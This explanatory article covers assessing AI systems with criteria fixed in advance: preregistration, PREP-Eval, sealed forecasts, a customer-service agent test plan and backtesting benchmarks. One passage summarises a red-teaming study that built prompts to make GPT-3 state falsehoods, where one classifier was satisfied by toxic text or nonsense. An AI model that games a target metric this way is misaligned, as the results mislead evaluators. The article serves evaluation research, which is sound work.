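# Assessing AI systems with predictions and criteria fixed in advance

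## What it means to fix an assessment in advance

Evaluators fix an assessment of an AI system in advance when they write down their predictions, test procedure and pass marks before they can know the results, and do not change them afterwards. Most published figures about AI systems instead come from running a finished system on a stored set of tasks and reporting the score. Companies choosing a product and governments judging a risk rely on both kinds of evidence, and specialists disagree about how much weight each deserves.

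OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, against 65.7% for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI already had the new score when it decided to publish it. By contrast, the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), part of a yearly review of the field, includes a forecast whose result was not available at publication. It predicts that once an AI agent has worked for customers for a month, it will fail half as often on tasks it has not seen before, with the underlying model unchanged. The review will grade the forecast in 2027. However, the forecast does not specify which agent, whose tasks or what counts as a failure, so the graders may have to decide this after seeing the results.

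### Fixed criteria and future outcomes

Discussions of AI evaluation often confuse whether the evaluators settled their criteria before anyone saw the results with whether the outcomes existed yet. An assessment is *frozen* if the evaluators recorded their predictions, procedure and criteria before they could know the results, and then kept to them. It is *prospective* if the outcomes did not exist when the evaluators recorded these. It is *retrospective* if it was scored on data or events that already existed, however strict its rules.

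Seismologists make these distinctions with particular care because their field has a long history of disputed predictions. *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* (Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues, 2018) describes a network of centres that test earthquake forecasts. A retrospective test compares a model with past earthquakes. A "pseudo-prospective" test splits past earthquakes by date, fits the model to the earlier ones and uses it to forecast the later ones. In both cases, the modeller may already have known something about the earthquakes used in the test and built it into the model, perhaps without noticing. Only a test against earthquakes that have not yet happened rules this out.

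Some AI forecasting benchmarks follow the pseudo-prospective pattern. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) give a language model the papers on a topic up to a cutoff date, ask it for up to five research ideas, and look for matches among papers from roughly the next three months. The same matching rule applies to every system. A second model scores each idea against a candidate paper from 0 to 3 on problem, method and specificity, and the idea counts as a match if its problem and method scores total at least 5 and its specificity score is at least 2. The protocol is frozen, but the test is not prospective because the papers, which date from 2024 and 2025, all existed before it ran. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, a model may have seen the later papers in training even though they were withheld from its input.

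The reverse also happens, when a prediction is made before the outcome is known but the criterion for judging it is not fixed. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Nobody had specified whose code counted, or which lines. A little over seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* judged the prediction probably false, even on the charitable reading that it concerned Anthropic alone. It estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines merged into the company's code, but closer to 90% if one also counts useful scripts that run once. After a year, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) was kinder, concluding that Amodei was wrong only in having put the point too simply. Both verdicts are defensible because the criterion was not fixed in advance.

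Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) report an experiment with both properties in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. They study p-hacking in research that uses a language model to label data. P-hacking means trying one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant. They chose two tasks with no real effect to find. One was spotting AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, before such text was common. On 25 March 2026 they registered the data, eleven set-ups of prompts and settings, and the threshold for a false effect (3% of valid answers labelled "AI", in the peer-review task). They also registered a rule for choosing the model. They would use the first eligible one released afterwards by any of four named companies, which turned out to be Grok 4.20. Of seven set-ups that had produced a false effect on the previous model, six did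 not produce one on Grok 4.20. A prospective test can use old material, such as these peer reviews, but the thing it measures must still lie in the future, as the answers of an unreleased model did here.

*When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) is an example of the remaining combination. It examines 928 price forecasts archived by an AI investment platform. Ramdowar states that the rules, cutoffs and analyses came after a first exploratory look at the archive.

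| | Outcomes did not exist yet | Outcomes already existed |
|---|---|---|
| **Criteria fixed before results** | Thomas and colleagues: thresholds registered in March 2026, then applied to a model released later | Li and colleagues: one matching rule for every system, applied to papers from 2024 and 2025 |
| **Criteria open, or set after results** | Amodei's 90% forecast: no rule for which code counts | Ramdowar: scoring rules for archived price forecasts, written after a look at the data |

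### Forecast, procedure and system version

Ramdowar's study does not fit its category neatly. The platform issued its forecasts between April and July 2026, about a quarter ahead of the prices they concerned, and nobody regenerated them later, so the forecasts were frozen but the scoring was not. The system was not fully frozen either, because the "fixed council" of ten AI configurations kept its composition while the version of the underlying Gemini model changed between batches. Calling an assessment frozen tells readers little unless they know whether the term refers to the forecast, the test procedure or the system version.

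A frozen forecast is a number or probability recorded before the event. In the trial behind *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), programmers estimated before each task how long it would take with and without AI. On average they expected AI to speed them up by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. The tools they used are long out of date, and the evaluation group METR (2026) considers the data from its follow-up experiment unreliable, mainly because more developers now decline to work without AI. But because the programmers in the original trial recorded their forecasts in advance, it is still possible to see how wrong they were.

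Fixing the procedure in advance means settling the data, prompts, scoring rules and exclusions. Testing AI also involves choices that a psychologist would not think to fix. Where one model grades another's answers, the template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) requires researchers to commit to the grading prompt and the grader's version. They must also say how they will handle refusals, because results can be quite different depending on whether refusals are dropped or counted as answers.

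The system version matters because a company can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. The earthquake centres handle the equivalent problem by installing time-varying models from registered source code and running them at the centres without the modellers' involvement. The version Thomas and colleagues would test did not exist yet, so they fixed the rule for choosing it in advance.

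Even a sincere claim that an assessment was fixed in advance can mislead. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents keep a stable identity, has frozen test questions and marking rules, but it describes its reported results as reruns, "not untouched preregistered first executions". Proving when a plan was fixed can also be hard. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) froze its plan at 09:16 UTC on 26 October 2026 and published a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The record of the time, however, is in the team's private repository with no independent timestamp. Readers can therefore check that a copy of the plan is unaltered, but they have to take its date on trust. A funding appeal on the site Manifund raises the same problem with pass marks. If a model passed at 85%, can anyone show that the evaluator picked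 85% before the run?

### Names for the practice

"Frozen prospective assessment" is a description, not an established term. Scientists who deposit a dated plan before collecting data call it preregistration. Forecasters speak of sealed forecasts. In medicine, prospective validation means testing a finished model on patients who arrive afterwards. A blind challenge is a contest whose organisers withhold the answers, and it need not be prospective. In Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, open from September to November 2026, entrants submitted code to predict whether an AI system had answered a question correctly, and the organisers scored it on responses that were already recorded but had never been released. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that also relies on secrecy, using cryptographically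 secure environments. Hidden answers can be leaked, a risk that does not arise when the outcomes do not exist yet. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (Tyner) reports on a competition that comes closer to that situation, since entrants' automated methods predict whether a published research claim will hold up in a new sample of data.

### Why the date matters

An evaluator who has seen the results can choose the metric that makes them look best. In Ramdowar's data, the platform's seven investment frameworks each forecast a direction. When at least six agreed, the sign of their average forecast was right 53.21% of the time, against 44.11% when fewer agreed. Scoring the direction that most frameworks chose, instead of the sign of the average, raises accuracy in the low-agreement cases to 54.27%, and the apparent advantage of agreement disappears. Ramdowar published both figures, but someone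 with a product to sell could have published only one without readers knowing.

Commercial developers have many such choices. *PREP-Eval*, a protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues for planning and registering AI evaluations, lists reporting only the benchmarks on which a system does well, testing it on training data, and comparing it only with rivals it beats. The choice of prompt is another, because trying one more takes almost no effort. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* describes a researcher who tests fifteen versions of a prompt before settling on one, which may be legitimate development. But if each version were an independent test, at the usual 5% significance level, of an effect that does not exist, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. Versions run on the same data are not independent, so the true figure is usually lower,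 but a reader who is told only about the winning version cannot correct for the others.

Changing the system can undermine an assessment as much as changing the analysis. *Aegix Pulse* (2026) points out that a team that keeps adjusting its product after each poor result fits the product to the test. To prevent this, the paper capped the number of modifications in advance and kept a record of every failed attempt.

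The system may also have seen the answers, either in its training data or through a web search that returns pages written after the event. Evaluators call this leakage. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports that telling a model to disregard what it knows cannot reproduce real ignorance, and that models with better reasoning were worse at following such instructions.

### From clinical trials to AI

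The idea came to AI from fields that had run into problems without it. Drug developers gain from showing that their drugs work, and Carro and colleagues write that this incentive led them to bury or play down evidence that drugs were ineffective or had side effects. Most jurisdictions now require researchers to register a clinical trial's methods and analysis plan, and get them approved, before the trial starts.

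Psychology took up preregistration after many published findings failed to replicate. Thomas and colleagues describe the case of Brian Wansink, whose laboratory at Cornell became famous for reporting that larger plates make people eat more. Investigators found that the group had split and reanalysed its data until effects appeared. Journals retracted eighteen papers, and Wansink resigned. To preregister a study, researchers upload their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan to a time-stamped repository before collecting data. They may still depart from the plan or explore the data, as long as readers can tell which results came from the plan.

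AI research has adopted the practice late and unevenly. The UK AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it used preregistration, according to Carro and colleagues, but *Reproducibility* (2025) found that AI research venues did not require it. The reporting template in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) now includes a question about whether a publicly verifiable, timestamped plan preceded the building of an evaluation. Not everyone in the fields that AI research borrowed preregistration from thinks it is worth adopting. In *I’ve Read the Evidence People Sent Me In Favor of Preregistration* (2026), the psychologist Luke Conway would give it only a small role in quality control.

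### Scoring a forecast

The score for a forecast stated as a probability should depend on how confident the forecaster was. The usual choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and evaluators average them over many questions. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, so an average above 0.25 is worse than answering 50% to every question.

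Forecasters cannot improve their expected score by stating a probability they don't believe. If an event has a true probability *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster who says 80% averages 0.16 if the events happen 80% of the time and 0.28 if they happen 60% of the time.

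Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events occur. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without skill. If half of all events happen, one who always says 50% is calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which events are more likely. Scores should therefore be compared with those of a simple baseline method. Ramdowar's AI council missed actual returns by 15.15 percentage points on average, slightly worse than the 14.99 points from predicting no price change at all.

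### Three positions

Carro and colleagues, like Thomas and colleagues, want evaluators to register a plan before they run a test, and then explain every departure from it. This takes time, and if the test concerns future outcomes, evaluators also have to wait for them.

Some researchers prefer to test on past data. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* accepts that predicting future events is the gold standard, but the answers may take years to check, and by then the model is obsolete. A backtest measures how a method would have done at an earlier date, using only what was known then, so its results are available immediately. *FinForesight* (2026), a backtesting benchmark for financial research, leaves open whether such results match live performance.

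A third group wants to measure systems in use. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, argue that static benchmarks give too little information about how systems perform once people depend on them. They point to drug regulation, where doctors and manufacturers keep reporting side effects after approval. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, go further and ask for evidence of how AI changes users' behaviour and work over time. A score computed from a system's output alone cannot provide that evidence.

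## The case for fixing the test in advance

People who evaluate AI systems often gain from a good result. Developers want customers, and academics want a finding that a journal will publish. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists ways in which such interests can distort the evidence without anyone inventing data. For example, a team could run three trials and publish only the one that favoured AI, or change its main analysis after an early look at the data and not mention it, even if every sentence in its paper were true.

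Advocates of registration argue that better reporting afterwards cannot solve this, because the missing information is about work left out of the report. Carro and colleagues looked at system cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model, including those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The cards gave very little information about why the developers had chosen their benchmarks, whether they had run others and left them out, or whether the test questions overlapped with the training data. When developers did justify a benchmark, they mostly cited its popularity.

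Several groups have designed standard forms for reporting evaluations. *EvalCards* (2025) proposes one, on the principle that reporting "is not a marketing exercise", though nobody has tested whether the form helps readers. The similarly named *Evaluation Cards* automatically gathers published scores, about 102,000 of them for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, developers and testers had left out at least one setting needed to reproduce the score. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a result, so readers could not check it against another organisation's.

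Complete forms would be an improvement, but a developer who ran twenty benchmarks and reported eight could fill in a perfect form for each of the eight without disclosing the other twelve. Carro and colleagues warn that factsheets of this kind "can just wash questionable practices a posteriori" and give a false sense of quality.

Michelle Vaccaro of MIT argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that publishing the code has the same limitation, because others can rerun the final experiment but not the versions the researcher tried and dropped. To show how much those versions can matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency to pull an estimate towards a number one has just seen. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and the true answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers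 gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. The results ranged from below zero to above 1 on an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all behave like people, and present the choice as a check on robustness.

The economist John Horton and colleagues wrote in 2023 that when an experiment on an AI system costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, it is hard to see what registration would add. Vaccaro replies that cost used to limit how many versions of a study researchers could try. Few psychologists can afford to recruit participants for fifty versions, but anyone can run fifty prompts. Researchers who reanalyse published studies now widely register their plans, even though reanalysis is also nearly free. Horton's point would be stronger if readers ran the other versions themselves, but Vaccaro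 doubts that reviewers working to a deadline will.

### PREP-Eval, phase by phase

Carro and colleagues turned the argument into a procedure, PREP-Eval, modelled on a late-1990s guide to data-mining projects. Evaluators complete three of its six phases before they register anything. In one of the worked cases, which is invented, a country's police use a face recognition system to search recordings from airports and stations, and the authorities are considering a newer system.

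In the first phase, evaluators write down their goals in two forms. The *project goal* is what somebody wants to find out and why. In the police case, it is whether the new system is better for use at airports and stations. The *technical objectives* express this as measurable quantities, such as how often each system misses a face or reports a false match, broken down by race, gender and age, with an error below 1%. Evaluators also list their staff, budget and constraints, and plan for what might go wrong. The evaluation does not include the authorities' eventual decision on whether to buy the system.

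Carro and colleagues separate a test's goal from its technical objective because many evaluators start by choosing what to measure and never say what the measurement is for. Another of their cases, a 2023 study by Stephen Casper and colleagues, shows how a test can meet its technical objective and miss its goal. The study used red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. As Carro and colleagues reconstruct it, the goal was to find varied, meaningful prompts that led GPT-3, an early language model, to state obvious falsehoods. The technical objective was to raise the share of false statements from about 30% to above 70%.

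Casper's team trained a classifier of falsehoods on labels from people, and prompts built with it drew out statements that were classified as false 74% of the time. Prompts built with a second classifier, trained on labels from ChatGPT, reached 76%, but the statements they drew out showed no tendency to be untrue and were mostly toxic text or code-like nonsense. An evaluator who had written down only a 70% target in advance would have counted the second set of prompts as the better result.

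PREP-Eval calls the main result of an evaluation the *estimator*. In statistics, an estimator is a rule that turns data into an estimate of an unknown quantity. Here it may be an average score on a benchmark, or a model of a system's abilities that predicts how the system will do on new tasks. The term is most useful where evaluators are tempted to report whatever they found. A red team can always produce a list of faults, and a longer list may only mean that the team worked longer. Carro and colleagues want the team to estimate the risk instead, from how likely each fault is to occur and how much harm it would do.

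In the second phase, design, evaluators survey the available methods, choose among them, and specify the analysis. They have to justify a benchmark by more than its popularity. In the face recognition case, they reject public benchmarks because the systems may have been trained on them, and use 1,000 hours of the previous year's recordings instead. They choose 1,500 faces, ten for each of 150 combinations of gender, age and race, and run both systems at their default settings. This plan is frozen but not prospective, because the recordings already exist.

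In the third phase, evaluators write a schedule and then deposit the whole plan in a time-stamped repository (step 3.2). They may keep the plan private or show it only to a regulator or review board. Carro and colleagues see an advantage in publishing it, because evaluators who may have to change their plan after outside comment cannot easily run the study first and register it afterwards.

Such comment could catch two mistakes in the face recognition plan. One snapshot a second for 1,000 hours makes 3.6 million snapshots, not the 360,000 in the plan. Ten people per combination are also unlikely to give an error below 1%, however many snapshots there are, because a system that fails on one picture of a face tends to fail on the next picture of it. Both mistakes are much easier to correct at step 3.2 than after ten weeks of an eighteen-week project.

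In the fourth phase, data collection, evaluators run pilots and then the full test, recording the system's version, settings and error messages as they go. In the fifth phase, they look over the data, carry out the planned analysis and check its assumptions. In the sixth and last phase, they draw conclusions, review how the evaluation went and decide what to do next. Step 6.4 completes the registration with a final report that lists and explains every departure from the plan. A dated record of such departures is called a *deviation log*.

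The log matters because PREP-Eval allows changes at several points after registration. Evaluators may adjust the protocol after a pilot (step 4.1), revise the analysis or the rules for excluding data after seeing the results (step 5.1), and refine their estimators if an assumption fails or the uncertainty is too high (step 5.3). Carro and colleagues accept these changes as long as the evaluators explain them. By a strict standard, though, an assessment whose exclusion rules changed at step 5.1 is no longer frozen, and readers should treat the revised part, which they can identify from the registration, as exploration.

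Five of the six worked cases apply PREP-Eval to studies that other researchers had already published. These cases show that evaluators could follow the procedure, but not whether following it changes what they report. Carro and colleagues advise against using PREP-Eval for very urgent work, pure exploration and routine tests whose methods everyone already accepts. They recommend it where the results will serve as evidence, for example in an audit.

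### What AI adds to an ordinary preregistration

Vaccaro argues that a plan for testing an AI agent must cover more than the participants, materials and analysis described in a psychologist's plan, and offers a template. In it, researchers give the model's exact identifier, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" rather than just "GPT-4", along with its settings, its limits on length and retries, and the date of access. They also include the full text of every prompt, because small changes in wording or formatting can alter the answers.

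Researchers filling in the template also disclose their pilot work: how many prompts they tried, which models they tested, and whether the early results shaped the hypothesis. Otherwise, a researcher could try dozens of set-ups, register the one that worked, and run it again as if for the first time. In PREP-Eval, pilots come after registration, so it records what they changed but has no comparable entry for experiments run before the plan. Vaccaro concedes that researchers can lie about their pilot work. The template also has them confirm that data collection has not begun, which doesn't prove that it hasn't but makes a false statement more damaging to their reputation.

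The template's rule on refusals also covers malformed replies, which the scoring program cannot read. Researchers choose in advance whether to drop such replies, ask again, fill in a value or count them as a separate category. Researchers who plan to check robustness by repeating a test on several models also name all the models beforehand and report every result. A finding that holds on all three models tested is much better evidence than one that holds on three of six when the other three go unmentioned.

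The template allows if-then rules for designs that have to adapt during the study. If accuracy in the pilot falls below 20%, for instance, the researchers lengthen the context by 500 tokens (word fragments), and if it exceeds 90%, they switch to harder questions from a reserve set. Critics object that any single registered set-up is arbitrary when thousands would have been reasonable. Vaccaro agrees and suggests registering a range of set-ups and the rule for combining their results.

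*Evaluation Cards* gives similar advice in a checklist drawn from 52 papers on evaluation practice. Under the checklist, evaluators register their hypotheses, thresholds and decision rules before a run, check that the test items and scoring code work, and say how they will classify refusals, partial answers and unreadable output. They also state how well they expect the system to do compared with a baseline, and how that expectation will limit their interpretation of the results. Few evaluators do this, although it takes one sentence. If a developer reports that a new agent completes 60% of a set of tasks, readers cannot tell whether the result fits the developer's understanding of the system. A developer who had predicted 80% beforehand would have to explain the shortfall.

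The public *Evaluation Cards* platform leaves commitments made before a run to separate registration systems, because its designers feared that evaluators would ignore a form with fields for things they never publish.

### Sealed bets

*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) applies the same thinking to forecasts that take years to check. Many companies and public bodies publish lists of emerging research topics, but Gracia found none that had scored its own past lists. Gracia proposes fixing four things before anyone can know the outcome: the date of the forecast, the population of candidates, the *verdict rule* (which defines success, failure and no result), and the comparison with chance. The list is also fixed at twenty topics, because a forecaster who could keep adding topics would eventually include a success.

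Gracia's verdict rule counts the records on a topic in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers. If *Y* is the year of the forecast and *n* the number of records in a year, then a topic is

- a champion if *n*(*Y*+3) ≥ 3 × *n*(*Y*−1) and *n*(*Y*+3) ≥ 100;
- a failure if *n*(*Y*+3) ≤ 0.7 × *n*(*Y*−1);
- without a verdict otherwise.

For a forecast dated June 2025, a topic with 40 records in 2024 counts as a champion if it has at least 120 in 2028, and as a failure if it has 28 or fewer. The rule measures how much people write about a topic, so a passing fashion can count as a champion.

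Gracia applied the protocol to a detector of emerging topics owned by Loxyn, a French company that sells the detector's lists. Gracia has a financial interest in Loxyn. The first results are retrospective and cover six yearly lists for 2017 to 2022, with 120 places in total.

| 120 places, 2017–2022 | Champions | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from all tracked topics | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| Random draw from the detector's own candidates | 26.7 | 15.1 |
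| The detector's lists | 85 | 3 |
| Most champions any lists could have held | 114 | |

The result depends heavily on the baseline. The detector found 47 times as many champions as a random draw from all topics, but only 3.2 times as many as a random draw from the candidates it had already narrowed down. Gracia judges the detector by the second figure, which isolates its skill in ranking. It also matters to count failures as well as champions. A simple growth ratio, applied to all topics, found 22 champions, well above chance, but also 47 failures.

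These figures are weaker evidence than they look, as Gracia says, because the team knew the verdicts during the months it spent developing the detector. The team also found that one revision had passed its check only because the check judged topics from 2021 using data up to 2025, which showed the later decline of the COVID-19 literature. The revision did far worse without that information. At an earlier stage, choosing a combination of methods after seeing the scores gave 88 champions, compared with 82 when the team chose without seeing them.

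The detector's advantage did hold under nine other versions of the verdict rule, ranging from 2.5 to 5.0 times chance. But outsiders cannot repeat the test, because the company keeps the detector's design and its candidate population secret.

The prospective part has no results yet. Gracia sealed six lists in September and October 2026, with cryptographic time-stamps to prove the dates. Five are due to be checked in early 2029 and one in early 2030, and only the last two sealed test the exact detector that produced the 85 champions. Gracia specified in advance how to interpret the results. If the lists match the past rate of about 14 champions in 20, the retrospective figures were sound. If they beat chance (about 4.5 in 20) but fall short of that rate, the figures were too optimistic. If they do not beat chance, the earlier success was an artefact of hindsight, and Gracia promises to publish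 that conclusion.

The third reading gives the exercise its value, but Gracia does not say how far above 4.5 a result must be to count as beating chance. At the historical rate, a random list of twenty would contain seven or more champions about 14% of the time, so people could disagree about whether a result of seven beats chance. Setting a threshold now would prevent that dispute.

In an exploratory and entirely retrospective study, Gracia also applied the verdict rule to eight research funders, including Wellcome, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the European Commission. For each funder and year, the study took up to twenty candidate topics that appeared in the most grants. Depending on the funder, between 20.8% and 35.8% of these topics became champions, compared with 70.8% for the detector and 22.3% for chance. This does not show that the detector judges research better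 than the funders do, because funders do not set out to pick topics that will produce many papers, and the study matched topics to grants by exact name, which a grant application may never use.

A threshold fixed in advance led Gracia to drop the claim that the detector was ahead of some funders. Gracia had decided to make that claim about a funder only if at least ten of the detector's champions appeared on the list before they first appeared in the funder's grants. An early count reached ten for four funders. A check of former names then showed, for example, that Wellcome had funded work on *Clostridium difficile* before biologists renamed it *Clostridioides difficile*. After the check, the count was no higher than seven for any funder. The NIH had named 56 of the detector's 63 distinct champions first.

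### A worked example: a customer-service agent

PREP-Eval includes the case of CHOPS, an AI customer-service system that a team tested as a course project at Tsinghua University. The project's stated goal was to find out whether language models could support or replace human customer service. But the team compared CHOPS only with other arrangements of language models, so no result could have shown whether they could. In Carro and colleagues' reconstruction of the plan, the team also didn't specify how much better CHOPS had to perform than those baselines.

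The retailer needs a human baseline and a number. Before the first customer reaches the agent, it registers this plan (all the figures are invented):

| Item | What the retailer writes |
|---|---|
| Goal | Decide whether the agent should answer all refund and delivery questions |
| Prediction | The agent will resolve 75% of requests and staff 70%; the chance of a pass is 90% |
| Sample | The next 8,000 customers, one request each, half to the agent and half to staff at random |
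| Baseline | The staff's rate in the same weeks |
| Resolved | The customer does not come back with the same problem within seven days |
| Pass | The agent's rate is at least 3 points above the staff's, with no more than 20 serious errors |
| Fail | The agent's rate is at least 3 points below the staff's, or it makes more than 20 serious errors |
| No result | Anything in between |
| Refusals | A refusal, an unreadable reply or a transfer to staff counts as unresolved |
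| Model update | Stop, report what happened, and start again with 8,000 new customers, once at most |

The sample size follows from the pass mark. If the agent and the staff both resolve 70% of requests, then with 4,000 customers on each side the standard error of the difference between them is √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 4,000), or about 1 percentage point. An agent no better than the staff will therefore show a 3-point lead by chance only about once in 600 tests, while an agent that resolves 75% will clear the 3-point mark about 98% of the time. With 500 customers on each side, an agent no better than the staff would show that lead about 15% of the time, which is why the retailer may not stop the test in the second week because it likes the early figures.

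The limit on serious errors, such as showing one customer another's data or paying a refund the firm does not owe, has the same purpose as Gracia's count of failures. The limit is needed because an agent could resolve nearly every complaint by refunding everyone.

Fixing the other items in advance prevents people from choosing them to suit the result. If the agent resolves 2,800 of its 4,000 requests and hands 600 to staff, its rate is 70% of all requests but 82% of those it kept, and a manager who wanted to launch would find reasons to prefer the second figure. Fixing the baseline can help the agent as well as hurt it. If the baseline is the staff's rate over the same period, and they manage only 66% because the season is busy, an agent at 69.5% passes, although it would have looked disappointing against last year's 70%.

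| Agent | Staff | Serious errors | Verdict | What the retailer can say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75.2% | 70.0% | 9 | Pass | The agent resolved more requests than staff, by about 3 to 7 points, and the prediction was close |
| 73.4% | 70.0% | 12 | Pass | The agent did better by about 1 to 5 points, but the retailer expected more |
| 71.5% | 70.0% | 8 | No result | The test did not settle which is better; the difference lies between about −0.5 and 3.5 points |
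| 66.0% | 70.0% | 7 | Fail | The agent did worse, by about 2 to 6 points |
| 76.0% | 70.0% | 31 | Fail | The agent resolved more requests but made more serious errors than the retailer had agreed to accept |

The second row shows why the prediction and the pass mark are separate entries. The agent passes, but if the retailer planned its staffing on a rate of 75%, it now knows to revise the plan. The forecast of a 90% chance of passing gets its own Brier score, which is 0.01 if the agent passes and 0.81 if it fails or the test gives no result.

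In the third row, the data make it unlikely that the agent is much worse than the retailer's staff, but the retailer should not announce that it is "as good as" them. Equal performance might well justify using the agent, since it costs less than a team of people, but in that case the retailer should have set a lower pass mark at the start. It cannot lower the mark for the finished test, or keep adding customers until the lead reaches 3 points, though it can register a second test with the lower mark and run it on new customers.

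The provider may also replace the model during the test, say after the agent has handled 2,600 requests. Adding 1,400 more from the new version would produce a figure that describes neither version. Under its plan, the retailer reports the first 2,600 as an unfinished test and starts again. It may use those conversations to improve the agent's instructions, but it may not count them in the new test. *Aegix Pulse* applied the same rule to its own test data once the team had seen them. The plan allows only one restart, so the retailer can't change the model and begin again after every disappointing month. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* dealt with changing models differently, by registering a rule for choosing the next one. A pass would apply only to the version that the retailer tested, and the provider may replace that version a month after launch.

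## The case for testing on past data

The retailer in that plan has to wait for thousands of new customers each time it tests a change to the agent. It could compare ten versions in an afternoon using last year's stored requests, although those requests would not show how customers react to the answers. People who build forecasting systems can face much longer waits, and many of them test on past data instead.

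### Quick answers on identical questions

FutureSearch builds and sells AI forecasting systems. Its paper *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) explains why the company does most of its development on questions that have already resolved, although its system was leading a live tournament of 163 bots at the time. In a live tournament, systems forecast events that have not happened yet. A team that changes its prompt must wait a few months to learn, from a few hundred questions, whether the change helped. By then the news, the mix of questions and the rival systems have changed, and the team cannot run its old prompt on last quarter's news. Entering both prompts side by side would make the comparison fair, but the team would still wait months for every answer.

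FutureSearch's benchmark, BTF-3, has 1,907 resolved questions. For each one, the company saved tens of thousands of web pages before the question resolved. A system searches the saved pages, makes a forecast and gets a score immediately. A full run takes hours and costs about $2,000.

Using identical questions also makes small differences between systems easier to detect. A hard question raises every system's Brier score, so two systems' scores tend to rise and fall together. Suppose both systems' scores have variance σ² across questions and correlation ρ. Over *n* questions, the variance of the difference between their averages is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/*n* if they answer the same questions, and 2σ²/*n* if each answers a separate set. FutureSearch found a correlation of 0.91 between two set-ups of one model, so comparing them on separate sets would take about eleven times as many questions for the same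 precision.

Large samples matter for the same reason. FutureSearch's system beat the best single-model agent in its comparison by 0.010, give or take 0.003, on 1,810 questions. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so on 50 questions it would be about 0.018, and a lead of 0.010 could easily be luck.

Evaluators can also hold everything constant except the part they want to study. In the FutureSearch paper *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) used an earlier set of 1,417 questions to separate research from judgment. When four agents did their own research, the one built on Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate, with a Brier score of 0.131. When the four underlying models read the same prepared notes and could not search, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 0.141 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.153. This suggests that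 Opus led because it found better information, which a live tournament that records only final forecasts could not have shown.

Outsiders can also repeat the work. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) are releasing the 287 questions from *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, along with the outcomes and code. Their archive search returns the same results on every run, so another laboratory can check a score or test another model.

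FutureSearch's system could end up fitted to the questions in the company's own backtest. The company therefore relies on live tournaments scored by other people for the final judgment of the system.

### Building a backtest

*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems can make the decisions a research group makes, such as which problem to work on next. The researchers first chose cutoff dates: 30 September 2025 for most questions about the following six months, 31 December 2025 for those about the following three months, and conference deadlines for questions about where to publish.

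They then restricted the evidence. Each task consists of a question, a cutoff date, a library of papers published by that date, and the type of decision required. The system has no web access and may use only the question, the library and what the model learned in training. The libraries hold 6,580 papers from four fields of AI, including language-model agents and image generation.

The answer key, based on papers published after the cutoff, stays hidden until scoring. The 500 tasks fall into four equal groups. Systems must pick the research direction that will gain momentum, identify the bottleneck in a field, rank the options for a research plan, or choose a venue for a project.

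Tian and colleagues then checked what the models might already know. They used only model versions whose stated training cutoff fell before 30 September 2025. For two of the four models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, they had to rely mainly on the developers' statements, so they also searched all 5,000 answers from those models for names that appeared only after the cutoff. They found 117 candidates, read them, and judged each to be the model's own proposal.

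Finally, they scored each answer from 0 to 1 on several measures, including agreement with the answer key and how persuasive a reviewer would find it. A statistical model trained on human ratings estimated the persuasiveness. The four language models, working alone without the library, averaged 0.617 for agreement, and three research agents built on the same models and using the library averaged 0.639. The gap in persuasiveness was wider, with the models averaging 0.60 and the agents 0.65. One agent's research plan was well supported by the literature but scored only 0.200 for agreement. The agent ranked the evaluation of embodied systems last because the tools were immature, but that immaturity was the reason it came first in the answer key.

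Tian and colleagues then added a check between gathering evidence and deciding. Among other things, it made the agent separate causes from symptoms. Agreement rose by 0.028, with a 95% interval from 0.015 to 0.040. In a live test, they would have had to wait another three to six months for this result.

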